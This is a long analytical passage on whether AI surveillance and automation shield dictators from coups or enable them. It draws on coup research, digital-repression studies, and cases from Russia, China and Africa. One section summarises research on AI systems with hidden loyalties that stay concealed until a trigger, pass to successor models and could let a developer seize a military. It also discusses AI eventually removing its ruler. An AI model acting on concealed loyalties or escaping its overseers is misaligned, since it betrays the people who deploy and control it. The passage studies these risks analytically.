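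Plans to replace officials are more ambitious. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister told a forum in Moscow that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. That was his opinion of what was possible, not a description of a working system. In 2026 the prime minister of the UAE announced that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Even if the government meets that target, an agent that issues licences or answers letters wouldn't protect the president from his guards.

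Clerks matter more once plotters have taken the capital and need to govern. In March 1920 soldiers loyal to Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin and drove out Germany's elected government. Many civil servants refused to work for him, a general strike stopped the trains and cut off the water, and he gave up after four days. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. An automated civil service would help a dictator get through a strike, but it would also have helped Kapp hold on to power after his coup.

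| Job | Automated or announced so far | Stage | Importance in a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsreaders | Generated presenters at RT | In use, according to RT's head | Low, unless plotters capture the studio |
| Officials in Russia | AI could replace half of them | A minister's opinion | Low at first, higher once plotters try to govern |
| Officials in the UAE | AI agents to run half of federal operations | A plan for 2028 | The same |
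| Police on patrol | Robots and drones | In use in some cities, with human staff | Moderate |
| Soldiers | Armed drones and ground robots | In use in wars, mostly under human control | Very high |
| Bodyguards and commanders | No known replacement by machines | None | Very high |

### Armed machines at home

Police and soldiers already use robots and drones inside their own countries and in territory they control. Patrol robots work alongside officers in several Chinese cities, mainly to film and talk to passers-by. In 2018 Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border. Ethiopia's government has used armed drones against rebels in the Tigray and Amhara regions, which is closer to ordinary war than to police work. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that AI policing can weaken the checks on a leader's authority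 and concentrate power in fewer hands. It calls the AI systems behind the effects seen so far "relatively primitive".

The war in Ukraine gives a better idea of what machines might do in a coup. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no infantry present. People steered those machines remotely. Some drones now use software to follow a target over the last stretch of flight, usually after an operator has picked it. A small team with such equipment might be able to hold a palace gate or block a road into the capital. But there is no public evidence that any ruler has replaced his bodyguards, or the troops around his capital, with machines that choose their own targets.

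Unmanned weapons also need many people. The US Air Force once estimated that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. A small drone needs far fewer, but someone still has to charge it, arm it, repair it and usually fly it, and any of these people could refuse on the day of a coup. Drones can also help a ruler's enemies. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas while President Nicolás Maduro was speaking.

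### The last-mile problem

Until machines can make arrests, a ruler who uses AI to find his enemies still needs people to deal with them, and those people may refuse. Lian calls this the last-mile problem, a term that delivery companies use for the final stretch to a customer's door.

Russia had this problem in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group, announced a mutiny online and sent an armed column up the main road to Moscow. Because the mutiny was public, Putin didn't need AI to detect it. Wagner occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don with hardly any resistance, and few ground units tried to stop the column. The air force attacked it and lost several aircraft. Putin promised on television to punish the mutineers, but that evening he accepted a deal that let them go.

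A ruler needs fewer people to arrest most insiders than to disperse a crowd. Police need thousands of officers to clear a capital's main square, but a dozen can arrest a minister at his desk, and a ruler can choose a dozen men carefully. Insiders with their own troops, as Prigozhin had, are the ones a ruler most needs to stop, and stopping them again takes a force too large to choose so carefully.

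Machines that could make the arrest themselves would solve this problem, but they would also act on the system's mistakes. An officer who doubts an order can delay it while he checks, which sometimes protects the ruler from such errors. In the earlier example of 3,000 insiders, the system flagged about 30 loyal people along with five plotters. Investigators could clear most of the 30, but machine guards that acted on every alert would seize them all, including any loyal general whose troops and friends might retaliate. This would worsen what Anastasopoulos and Lian call the calibration dilemma, because each false positive would lead straight to an arrest or a killing.

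Soldiers who might disobey a ruler might also disobey the people who try to overthrow him. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev planned to storm the Russian parliament building while Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, was inside. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed on its third day. If Alpha had been made up of machines commanded by the KGB chief, who was one of the plotters, it would probably have attacked.

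### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, April 2025) examines what would happen if this human check disappeared. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and anyone who stages a coup needs soldiers to cooperate. If machines did all these jobs, one person could in principle seize a state without human help.

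The argument assumes AI that does not yet exist, which would have to be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning, and able to control robots that do everything a soldier does. Forethought says the dangers it describes depend on AI far more capable than that of 2025, and that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

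One danger is that AI systems will openly obey a single leader. A president who commands the armed forces can demand, with apparent legitimacy, that military AI follow his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. A government at war might also rush them into service before settling such questions.

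In a democracy this would allow a leader to overthrow the constitution. A dictator may already be able to ignore his constitution, but he would gain an army that no general could turn against him. Forethought points out that a ruler who took power with human allies could later replace them with machines. The allies would then lose the threat of rebellion, which in Svolik's theory is their only real hold over him.

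Another danger is that an AI system could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the army while obeying someone else, such as the head of the company that developed it, an official or a foreign government. A ruler who bought robot guards might not find out whom they obeyed until a coup had begun.

Researchers have shown that AI models can hide an aim until a certain condition is met. Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect, and that slipping a hidden loyalty into a major AI system would be very hard because many people would be involved and might notice. It could become easier if AI did most of the work of building new AI, since fewer people would see what went into each system. A system with a hidden loyalty might also pass it on to its successors.

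AI companies have moved some way towards that condition. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Neither shows that anyone could build a new model unobserved, because writing code is only part of the work and people still supervise it. Forethought accepts that methods for detecting hidden loyalties may improve as fast as methods for creating them, but worries that inspectors will have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to its systems.

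The remaining danger is that a few people will have much better AI than everyone else. Training the best models is expensive, so fewer organisations may be able to compete, and a government might merge them into one project. Within a project, executives or officials might limit access to themselves on security grounds. Stix and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, which could let them gain power without outsiders noticing. Someone with such an advantage could use it to plan a conventional coup, or to find out which military systems would carry out his orders.

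These dangers could combine to produce a military coup. The head of state or a general could give orders to machines that obey him, the developer could use a loyalty he had hidden in them, or a hacker could take them over. Each of these routes requires an army that already uses autonomous weapons widely. Someone could also secretly build his own force without using the army's machines, if AI and robots could design and produce weapons quickly enough.

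Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so a coup may not require a fully automated army. But in Singh's account, other forces often stand aside because their commanders expect the coup to win. If a few hundred robots captured the palace, human commanders elsewhere would still have to decide whether to accept the new ruler. They might be less willing if they thought he planned to replace them next.

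Nobody would have to persuade a fully automated army to take part in a coup. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, robots that already had their orders would have carried on despite Erdoğan's video call, unless he could send them new ones. A coup would depend much less on what officers believed and much more on who controlled the machines.

### Who would hold the controls?

A ruler could keep sole control of his machines, but he sleeps, travels and falls ill. If he lets other people give orders in his absence, any of them might use the machines against him. Requiring two people to agree, as armies do before launching some nuclear weapons, reduces this danger.

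This rough comparison assumes that three officials share the controls with the ruler. Each official has a 1 percent chance per year of wanting to seize power, and a 5 percent chance of being absent or unwilling when the ruler needs the machines. The table assumes that these chances are independent.

| Who can activate the machines | Chance of a seizure over ten years | Chance that the machines can act in an emergency |
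|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| Any two together | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Only all three together | About 0.001% | 86% |

Requiring two officials to act together protects a ruler less than the estimate suggests, because the estimate assumes that officials act independently, and plotters recruit one another. If an official who wanted power had a 20 percent chance of winning over each of the other two, the risk of a seizure over ten years would rise from 0.3 percent to about 10 percent. Such a plot would work like a traditional conspiracy, but with two members instead of ten. It would also be harder to detect through surveillance, because officials who share the controls have good reason to meet.

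A safeguard on the controls also depends on the ruler's communications. In August 1991, coup plotters isolated Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and cut his telephone lines, and the officers who carried his nuclear briefcase went back to Moscow without him. A ruler in that position couldn't order robot guards to rescue him. He could tell them in advance to act if they lost contact, but then a broken cable might start a battle in the capital.

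Ben Ali's takeover in Tunisia raises the harder question of whether the machines should obey a person or an office. Guards built to obey the lawful president would have obeyed Ben Ali once the doctors had signed their statement. If the guards had been built to obey Bourguiba personally, they would have kept following an ailing man of 84, and nobody could have commanded them after his death. A usurper could also try to use any method meant for transferring control to an heir.

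Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It wrote these recommendations for democracies, and a dictator could adopt only part of them. Several suppliers might suit him for the same reason several security services do. But the limit on how much one person can direct would apply to him too, and without it, a rival who captured his controls could seize the state.

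### Before the machines are ready

A programme to replace officers with machines could put a ruler in more danger this year, even if it is meant to make him safe in five years, because officers can see the replacement coming and still have their troops when it is announced. In the earlier model of a pre-emptive coup, an insider values keeping his office at 4 and a successful coup at 10. If he thinks there is a 75 percent chance that he will lose his position to machines, waiting is worth 1 to him, so he should join any coup with more than a 10 percent chance of success.

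De Bruin found that coup attempts rose after rulers created new armed forces, which suggests that the danger is real. Those forces consisted of people, and soldiers had no reason to think that a new presidential guard would replace the whole army. Machines that might replace it would give more officers a reason to act. But the machines may be useful from the first day, while a new guard regiment takes months to recruit and train.

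A careful ruler would therefore describe the machines as help for his soldiers and introduce them slowly, perhaps promising to protect officers' pay and rank. The officers would have reason to doubt the promise, because he would need them less each year. He might also find it easier to start by replacing people with little power, such as sentries and drivers, which would leave the generals, who are the most dangerous, until last.

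### Could a dictatorship last forever?

If a ruler did get through this period, machines might keep his regime in place for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case for this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do at least nearly everything a human mind can, could let an institution pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer. They argue that this would be technically possible but don't predict that it will happen.

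Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want different things. Nikita Khrushchev, for example, governed differently from Stalin. An AI system's goals would be stored as data, which computers can copy exactly and check for errors. An institution run by AI could keep copies in many places so that no accident destroyed them all. If later systems began to interpret the founder's wishes differently, it could restart an early version and compare the two. The same kind of AI could staff the army, the police and the ministries, so there would be no general to stage a coup, and a workers' strike would not matter.

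If AI could continue a dictator's policies after his death, he wouldn't need a reliable heir. This would solve the problem of succession, which Caplan considers central to how long totalitarian regimes last. Forethought similarly claims that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely by using AI to preserve and pursue their goals.

The argument depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Engineers would have to know how to give an AI system precise goals and be sure that it kept them, which nobody can yet do reliably. If they failed, the system might eventually remove the dictator, a possibility that Forethought also raises. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also assume an institution strong enough to defeat outside threats, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up. A dictator who controls one medium-sized country doesn't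 have that protection, and perfectly obedient guards wouldn't save him from an invasion like the American-led one that overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003.

Automation in today's dictatorships provides little evidence either way. RT's presenters and the UAE's planned agents don't replace anyone who could arrest a ruler, and current drones depend on people who could. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, a discussion published by Truex, the political scientist Molly Roberts expects AI to work much like social media, which people sometimes used to organise and governments sometimes used to repress. Her comparison fits tools that both sides can use, but it would fit much less well if only the ruler had a robot army.

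A regime could also last far longer than any before it without lasting forever, and its individual rulers might gain much less. In Svolik's data, illness or death ended 86 spells in office. Obedient machines wouldn't have prevented those exits, and each one would have raised the question of who would command the machines next.

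## Have heavily monitored regimes had fewer coups?

If surveillance protects a ruler from insiders, heavily monitored dictatorships should have fewer coups than similar ones that monitor less. No published cross-country study seems to have tested this. Researchers have come closest by studying whether online censorship and surveillance reduce protest or help regimes survive.

### Protest, survival and coups

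*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) tracks dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. It scores each one's digital repression using country experts' ratings of six practices: censoring social media, monitoring it, shutting it down, running state-controlled alternatives to it, filtering the internet, and shutting down the internet. It measures protest using a database of anti-government demonstrations with at least 50 participants.

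Protest became less common after a regime's score rose. An increase of one unit, slightly more than the typical variation, lowered the chance of any protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a usual 58 percent, and reduced the amount of protest by roughly 6 to 10 percent. Most alternative models gave similar results, although a few estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

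The results for survival were weaker. The data contain 41 regime collapses, about 3.8 percent of regimes a year. When Frantz and colleagues compared regimes with one another, those scoring one unit higher had a risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, roughly a third of the usual risk. But they found no statistically significant difference using two other standard methods, and when they compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero. The more repressive regimes may have lasted longer for reasons unrelated to the internet.

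Even a firm result on survival would be weak evidence about coups. A coup that only replaces one general with another doesn't count as a regime collapse. Coups also ended only about 9 percent of the dictatorships that fell in those years, while protests ended 23 percent. At that rate, about four of 41 collapses would be coups. If all four happened in the less repressive half of the sample, surveillance would seem to work very well, but luck alone would produce that pattern one time in 16.

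The finding on protest doesn't settle the question either. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, points out that a ruler needs to know elites' intentions to manage them, but the public's grievances and preferences to manage the public. According to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. That loss of anonymity doesn't affect generals, whom the regime could already identify.

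Less protest could still mean fewer coups, since unrest gives plotters an opportunity, but this may depend on the kind of unrest. The political scientist Adam Scharpf argues that when armies are fighting insurgents, strikes trigger coup attempts but demonstrations and riots don't, because soldiers take strikes as a sign that the enemy is getting stronger. Digital repression might even make coups more likely by worrying officers, even if it reduces protest. Frantz and colleagues found that regimes used more torture and political killing as their digital repression increased, and violence against protesters can split the elite.

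Two recent studies focus more on elites, though neither reports a result for coups. *When Algorithms Replace Parties* (Martínez Pérez, 2026) compares 65 autocracies between 2000 and 2023, using an index that tracks the spread of AI surveillance such as facial recognition and predictive policing. Where regimes adopted it, ruling elites appeared more united, leaders had more personal power and ruling coalitions were smaller. Martínez Pérez argues that when insiders know the ruler can watch them, they hide their opinions and talk to one another less, which makes it harder for them to bargain with the ruler as a group.

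People who talk to one another less would also find it harder to organise a coup. But the study measures unity with a dataset of expert judgments, and insiders who hide their opinions from the ruler presumably hide them from outside experts too, so a frightened elite might get the same score as a loyal one.

In *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, Yoo and Moon (2025) studied 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014 and found that autocrats whose regimes used more online disinformation were more likely to stay in power. They see disinformation partly as a weapon against rival elites, since a ruler can use it to justify a purge. But the result doesn't show that monitoring prevents coups, because it concerns disinformation rather than surveillance and covers every way a ruler might lose power.

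### Why a low coup rate can mislead

Even if heavily monitored regimes had fewer coups, the type of regime could explain the difference. Party-based regimes and rich monarchies have fewer coups than military regimes and can also better afford surveillance. In the made-up example below, monitoring has no effect on coups.

| Type of regime | Heavily monitored | Lightly monitored | Chance of a coup attempt per year |
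|---|---|---|---|
| Party-based | 80 regimes | 20 regimes | 1% |
| Military | 20 regimes | 80 regimes | 6% |
| All regimes together | 2% a year | 5% a year | |

The heavily monitored regimes have 60 percent fewer coup attempts only because more of them are party-based. China is a real example of the same problem. Insiders there last moved successfully against the top leadership in October 1976, when Mao's successor had the Gang of Four arrested. The party then went decades without a coup before it had facial recognition, so its more recent stability is poor evidence that AI prevents coups.

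Researchers can limit their comparisons to party-based regimes, or compare each regime with its own past, but the results can still mislead because rulers also buy surveillance when they feel threatened. Chinese police bought more facial recognition after unrest, and a ruler who distrusts his generals may likewise buy more surveillance. Rulers who survive a coup attempt also tend to restrict civil liberties for everyone, partly to prevent future revolts. If rulers with an 8 percent annual risk of a coup attempt bought a system that halved it, and those with a 4 percent risk bought nothing, both groups would have the same rate of attempts, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the system had no effect.

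Records of foiled plots are another obstacle, because rulers can hide, exaggerate or invent plots. In 2017 a senior Chinese official, Liu Shiyu, said that six fallen politicians and generals, including Zhou Yongkang, had plotted to seize power, but the authorities published no evidence that outsiders could check. Burkina Faso's military government has announced several foiled plots since 2022, including one in January 2026. Some may well be real, since officers there have often taken power.

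Better monitoring could increase the number of foiled plots on record while reducing the number of successful coups. A study that counted every announced plot as an attempt might therefore find that surveillance makes coups more common.

Existing scores for digital repression also don't measure how closely rulers watch their officers. Frantz and colleagues combined six practices, of which only social media monitoring is surveillance, and it concerns the public. A ruler who shut down the internet every month and never watched his officers could score higher than one who read all their messages. The scores correlate only weakly with two separate counts of internet shutdowns (0.20 and 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). Frantz and colleagues think this is because those counts include many local shutdowns, whereas the experts behind the scores judged whole countries. The data also end in 2017,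 before security services could use today's language models.

Tunisia, Myanmar and Sudan were among the dozen regimes with the highest average scores for digital repression, yet an uprising or a coup later brought down the government in all three. These cases show that a regime with a high score can still have a coup, but three cases can't show whether digital repression makes coups rarer.

More recent scores have similar limits. Feldstein and Joshi count 91 countries with above-average digital repression in 2025, up from 86 in 2021. Scores have also risen in the United States, Argentina and Italy, where protecting the ruler from generals is not an obvious reason to buy surveillance.

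### Coups and surveillance in Africa

Africa allows a rough comparison, because many of its governments have bought AI surveillance and ten of the eleven successful coups between 2020 and 2025 took place there. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, published a report on surveillance systems that Chinese companies sell as "smart city" products. According to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), the report covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. These eleven governments have spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and car-tracking technology. The real total must be higher, because figures were missing for two of the countries and incomplete for the other nine.

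None of the eleven buyers had a successful coup between 2020 and 2025, while eight other African countries did. But eight countries drawn at random from Africa's 55 would include none of the buyers about 15 percent of the time.

The other 44 countries are also a poor comparison group, because some of them bought surveillance. CSIS's *China’s Smart Cities in Africa* lists nine countries that use Chinese-backed systems, five of which are not in the 2026 study: Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Morocco and South Africa. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) adds Malawi. None of these six had a successful coup in the period either. If they are counted as buyers, the probability that randomly distributed coups would miss every buyer falls to about 4 percent.

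That still doesn't mean surveillance prevented coups, because some countries are more prone to coups than others. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are poor countries whose armies were losing ground to jihadist insurgents, and all three had a history of coups. Buyers may also have been more stable to begin with. Chinese state-linked banks finance many of the projects with loans, according to CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*. Banks have reason to prefer governments that will last long enough to repay them.

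The result also depends on when the comparison starts. Between 2013 and 2019, the armies of Egypt, Zimbabwe and Algeria, all on the list of eleven, forced out their countries' presidents, though in Algeria mass protests came first. If the comparison started in 2013, surveillance would look much less effective against coups, unless researchers could show that these governments bought their systems only after the presidents were forced out.

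Spending also doesn't follow the risk of a coup. Nigeria, the largest buyer, spent more than $470 million, or about $2 per inhabitant. Mauritius, the second largest, spent $456 million, or about $360 per inhabitant, though it has no regular army. Several buyers aren't dictatorships, and voters in Zambia, Senegal and Mauritius have removed their governments since 2021.

When the researchers found the systems being used politically, the targets were mostly outside the regime. Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition against activists, protesters and opposition leaders, according to CIVICUS. Inter Press Service reports that the authorities in Mozambique put smart cameras where the opposition is concentrated. Governments could also use these cameras to follow a colonel's car, but the evidence doesn't show that they do.

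Counting only successful coups misses plots that were stopped, and Nigeria may have had one. In October 2025 its military announced the arrest of 16 officers, at first for indiscipline. In January 2026 it said that some officers would face trial for plotting to overthrow the government. If the accusation is true, the largest buyer on the list stopped a serious plot, though there is no public sign that its cameras helped.

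Sudan's intelligence service bought spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team in 2012, but Bashir's generals still overthrew him seven years later. In 2022 journalists traced a delivery of a newer spyware, Predator, to the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. A survey would count both purchases as Sudanese surveillance, but the second belonged to a commander who was about to go to war with the army. Surveillance tools held by several factions might make coups harder while making fights between those factions worse.

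### What Russia knew about Prigozhin's mutiny

Russia requires phone and internet companies to give the FSB direct access to their traffic. Yevgeny Prigozhin still launched the Wagner mutiny on 23 June 2023. Several accounts suggest that the security services knew something in advance.

Prigozhin had spent months insulting the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, in public videos. On 10 June the defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Prigozhin refused, and Putin supported the ministry. A security service could see from public information alone that Prigozhin had a motive to act before 1 July.

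American intelligence agencies saw signs by mid-June that Prigozhin was preparing armed action, according to The Washington Post. The Wall Street Journal, citing Western officials, reported that he planned to capture Shoigu and Gerasimov during a visit to southern Russia. In this account, the FSB discovered the plan two days before he meant to carry it out, and he started early because he learned of the leak.

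Viktor Zolotov, the head of Russia's National Guard, confirmed part of this a few days after the mutiny, when he said that leaks from Prigozhin's camp had indicated it would take place between 22 and 25 June. He didn't explain how the leaks reached the authorities, which could have been through an informer, an intercepted call or both.

It is less certain when Putin himself knew. In July 2023 The Washington Post quoted Ukrainian and European security officials who said that Russian services had warned him at least two or three days before the mutiny. They said guards strengthened security at the Kremlin and other sites, but Putin gave no order to stop the mutiny. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called this nonsense. The officials came from governments hostile to Putin, and it suited them for him to look indecisive. There is fairly good evidence that the security services had a few days' warning,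 but much weaker evidence that Putin received it and did nothing.

Prigozhin would have been hard to arrest even with an early warning. He was usually among his own men, who had tanks and air defences and had just fought a long battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. Arresting him might have started the fight that Putin wanted to avoid. Putin had also profited from Wagner for years, in Africa as well as Ukraine, and he may have taken Prigozhin's threats for another attempt to bargain.

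Zolotov said that the authorities had concentrated their forces around Moscow. That would explain why Wagner met so little resistance on the road, but it also shows how few troops the authorities could spare or trust. American officials told The New York Times that General Sergei Surovikin, a senior commander in the war, had known of the plan beforehand. The Kremlin dismissed this as speculation. Surovikin publicly urged Wagner to turn back on the first night, but he lost his command of the aerospace forces that August. If he did know, he may have failed in his duty to report the plot.

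According to the Wall Street Journal, Prigozhin acted sooner because his plan had been discovered. The 1 July deadline also hurried him, since he expected to lose his force if he waited. Better monitoring might have given the Kremlin another week, but that would have helped only if it had used the time to move reliable troops or offer him a deal.

Whether this was a coup attempt is debatable. Prigozhin said afterwards that he had wanted to save Wagner and protest against the conduct of the war, not to overthrow the government. A dataset that counts only attacks on the sitting executive could leave the mutiny out. Russia, which had half a million AI cameras at the time, would then appear to have had no coup attempt that year, even though armed men held one of its military headquarters.

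Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny began. Western officials believe the Kremlin arranged the crash, which the Kremlin denies.

### The purge of China's high command

Chinese generals have not staged a coup against Xi Jinping, but he has removed an unusually large number of them. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Six officers joined him on it in October 2022, and by the end of January 2026 the authorities had removed or begun investigating five of them.

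The purge became visible in July 2023, when Xi replaced both heads of the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles. Li Shangfu, the defence minister and a member of the commission, disappeared from public view that August and lost his post in October. In June 2024 the party expelled him and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, for bribery. Miao Hua, who oversaw political loyalty and promotions in the armed forces, was suspended that November.

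In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior officers, including Miao and He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. It accused them of serious crimes involving extremely large sums of money. On 24 January 2026 it announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Of the original six, only Zhang Shengmin, who was in charge of military discipline, remained.

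The charges against Zhang Youxia and Liu were more political. The army's newspaper accused them of undermining the system that gives the commission's chairman final authority over the armed forces. This comes close to accusing them of disloyalty to Xi, but it does not accuse them of planning a coup. The Wall Street Journal also reported an allegation that Zhang had passed nuclear secrets to the United States. The authorities have not publicly confirmed the allegation, and some analysts doubt it.

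Rumours of coups have circulated alongside these events, and a careless dataset could mix the two.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Five of the six officers lost their posts or came under investigation | Official announcements |
| They took bribes or were disloyal to Xi | Official accusations, with no public evidence |
| Zhang Youxia passed on nuclear secrets | A press report of an allegation |
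| The army put Xi under house arrest in September 2022 | Social media posts, which he disproved by appearing in public within days |
| Zhang had taken real power from Xi by mid-2025 | Online rumours, which fit badly with his later fall |
| Zhang planned to seize Xi in January 2026 | Unverified stories from commentators abroad |

The confirmed events could mean that monitoring worked. If these officers were corrupt or disloyal, Xi found out and removed them before they could threaten him. There is no confirmed report that any of them resisted or their troops moved to help, so he evidently controlled the people who made the arrests.

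The same events could mean that control had failed. Xi had chosen these men himself. He had known Zhang for decades and kept him on past the usual retirement age, and he had promoted He Weidong unusually fast. If their loyalty was in doubt by 2026, either the 2022 vetting had missed it or they had changed since. The procurement investigation also suggests that detection was slow. In July 2023 the army's equipment department publicly asked for tips about corrupt purchases going back to October 2017, and Li had run the department for most of that period. If the army had good data on its own generals, it might not have needed to ask for tips going back almost six years.

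Some of the officers may have been loyal and no more corrupt than was usual in the army. He Weidong and Miao belonged to a different network from Zhang's, and rival generals may have denounced one another. Xi may also have removed them because he was strong enough to do it safely, which fits Sudduth's finding that rulers purge when the risk of a coup is low. Each explanation would lead us to expect many purged generals and no coup.

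Evidence about how each case began would help distinguish between these explanations. An alert from a monitoring system, followed by proof of a recent plot, would support the first. A rival's accusation about old bribes would point to factional struggle. China has published neither kind of detail, and there is no public evidence that AI exposed any of these officers.

### The data that could test the claim

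A proper test would start with surveillance aimed at elites. For each regime, researchers would need to know when monitoring of officers, ministers or the ruler's relatives began, when software rather than people started to analyse the information collected, and whether the results went to the ruler or only to his security chief.

They would then match these dates with a list of plots that separates rumours, official accusations, foiled plots with independent evidence, failed attempts and successful coups. The list should also record how the authorities learned of each plot. If informers exposed most of the foiled plots in regimes with AI, the software may have added little protection.

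Even with good records, researchers might need decades to answer this question. Suppose monitoring halves the annual chance of a coup attempt from 4 percent to 2 percent. A study would need about 1,140 years of rule in monitored regimes, and as many in unmonitored ones, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 60 dictatorships in the world, half of them monitored, collecting those data would take about 38 years. If researchers could count every serious plot, and plots were three times as common as attempts, it would take about 12 years. But they would also have to count the plots nobody discovered, because monitoring changes the share that get discovered.

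Researchers could learn more from cases in which a regime gained or lost surveillance for reasons unrelated to its risk of a coup. Israel might have created such cases in 2021, when it cut the list of countries eligible for its cyber exports. If some rulers lost access to spyware that they had used on their officers, researchers could check whether plots then became more common in those countries than in countries that kept it. Researchers would first have to establish which rulers had used the spyware on officers, and whether those who lost it found a replacement.

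The most useful records are probably in the security services' archives, which outsiders can usually read only after a regime has fallen. Citizens saved much of the Stasi's archive when East Germany collapsed, and Syria's intelligence agencies left many files behind when Bashar al-Asad fled in December 2024. Files from a regime that used AI could show which insiders the AI flagged, how officers responded to each alert, and which alerts led them to a real plot. Researchers would still have to interview former plotters, as Singh did for his study of coups, to learn about plots the security service missed.
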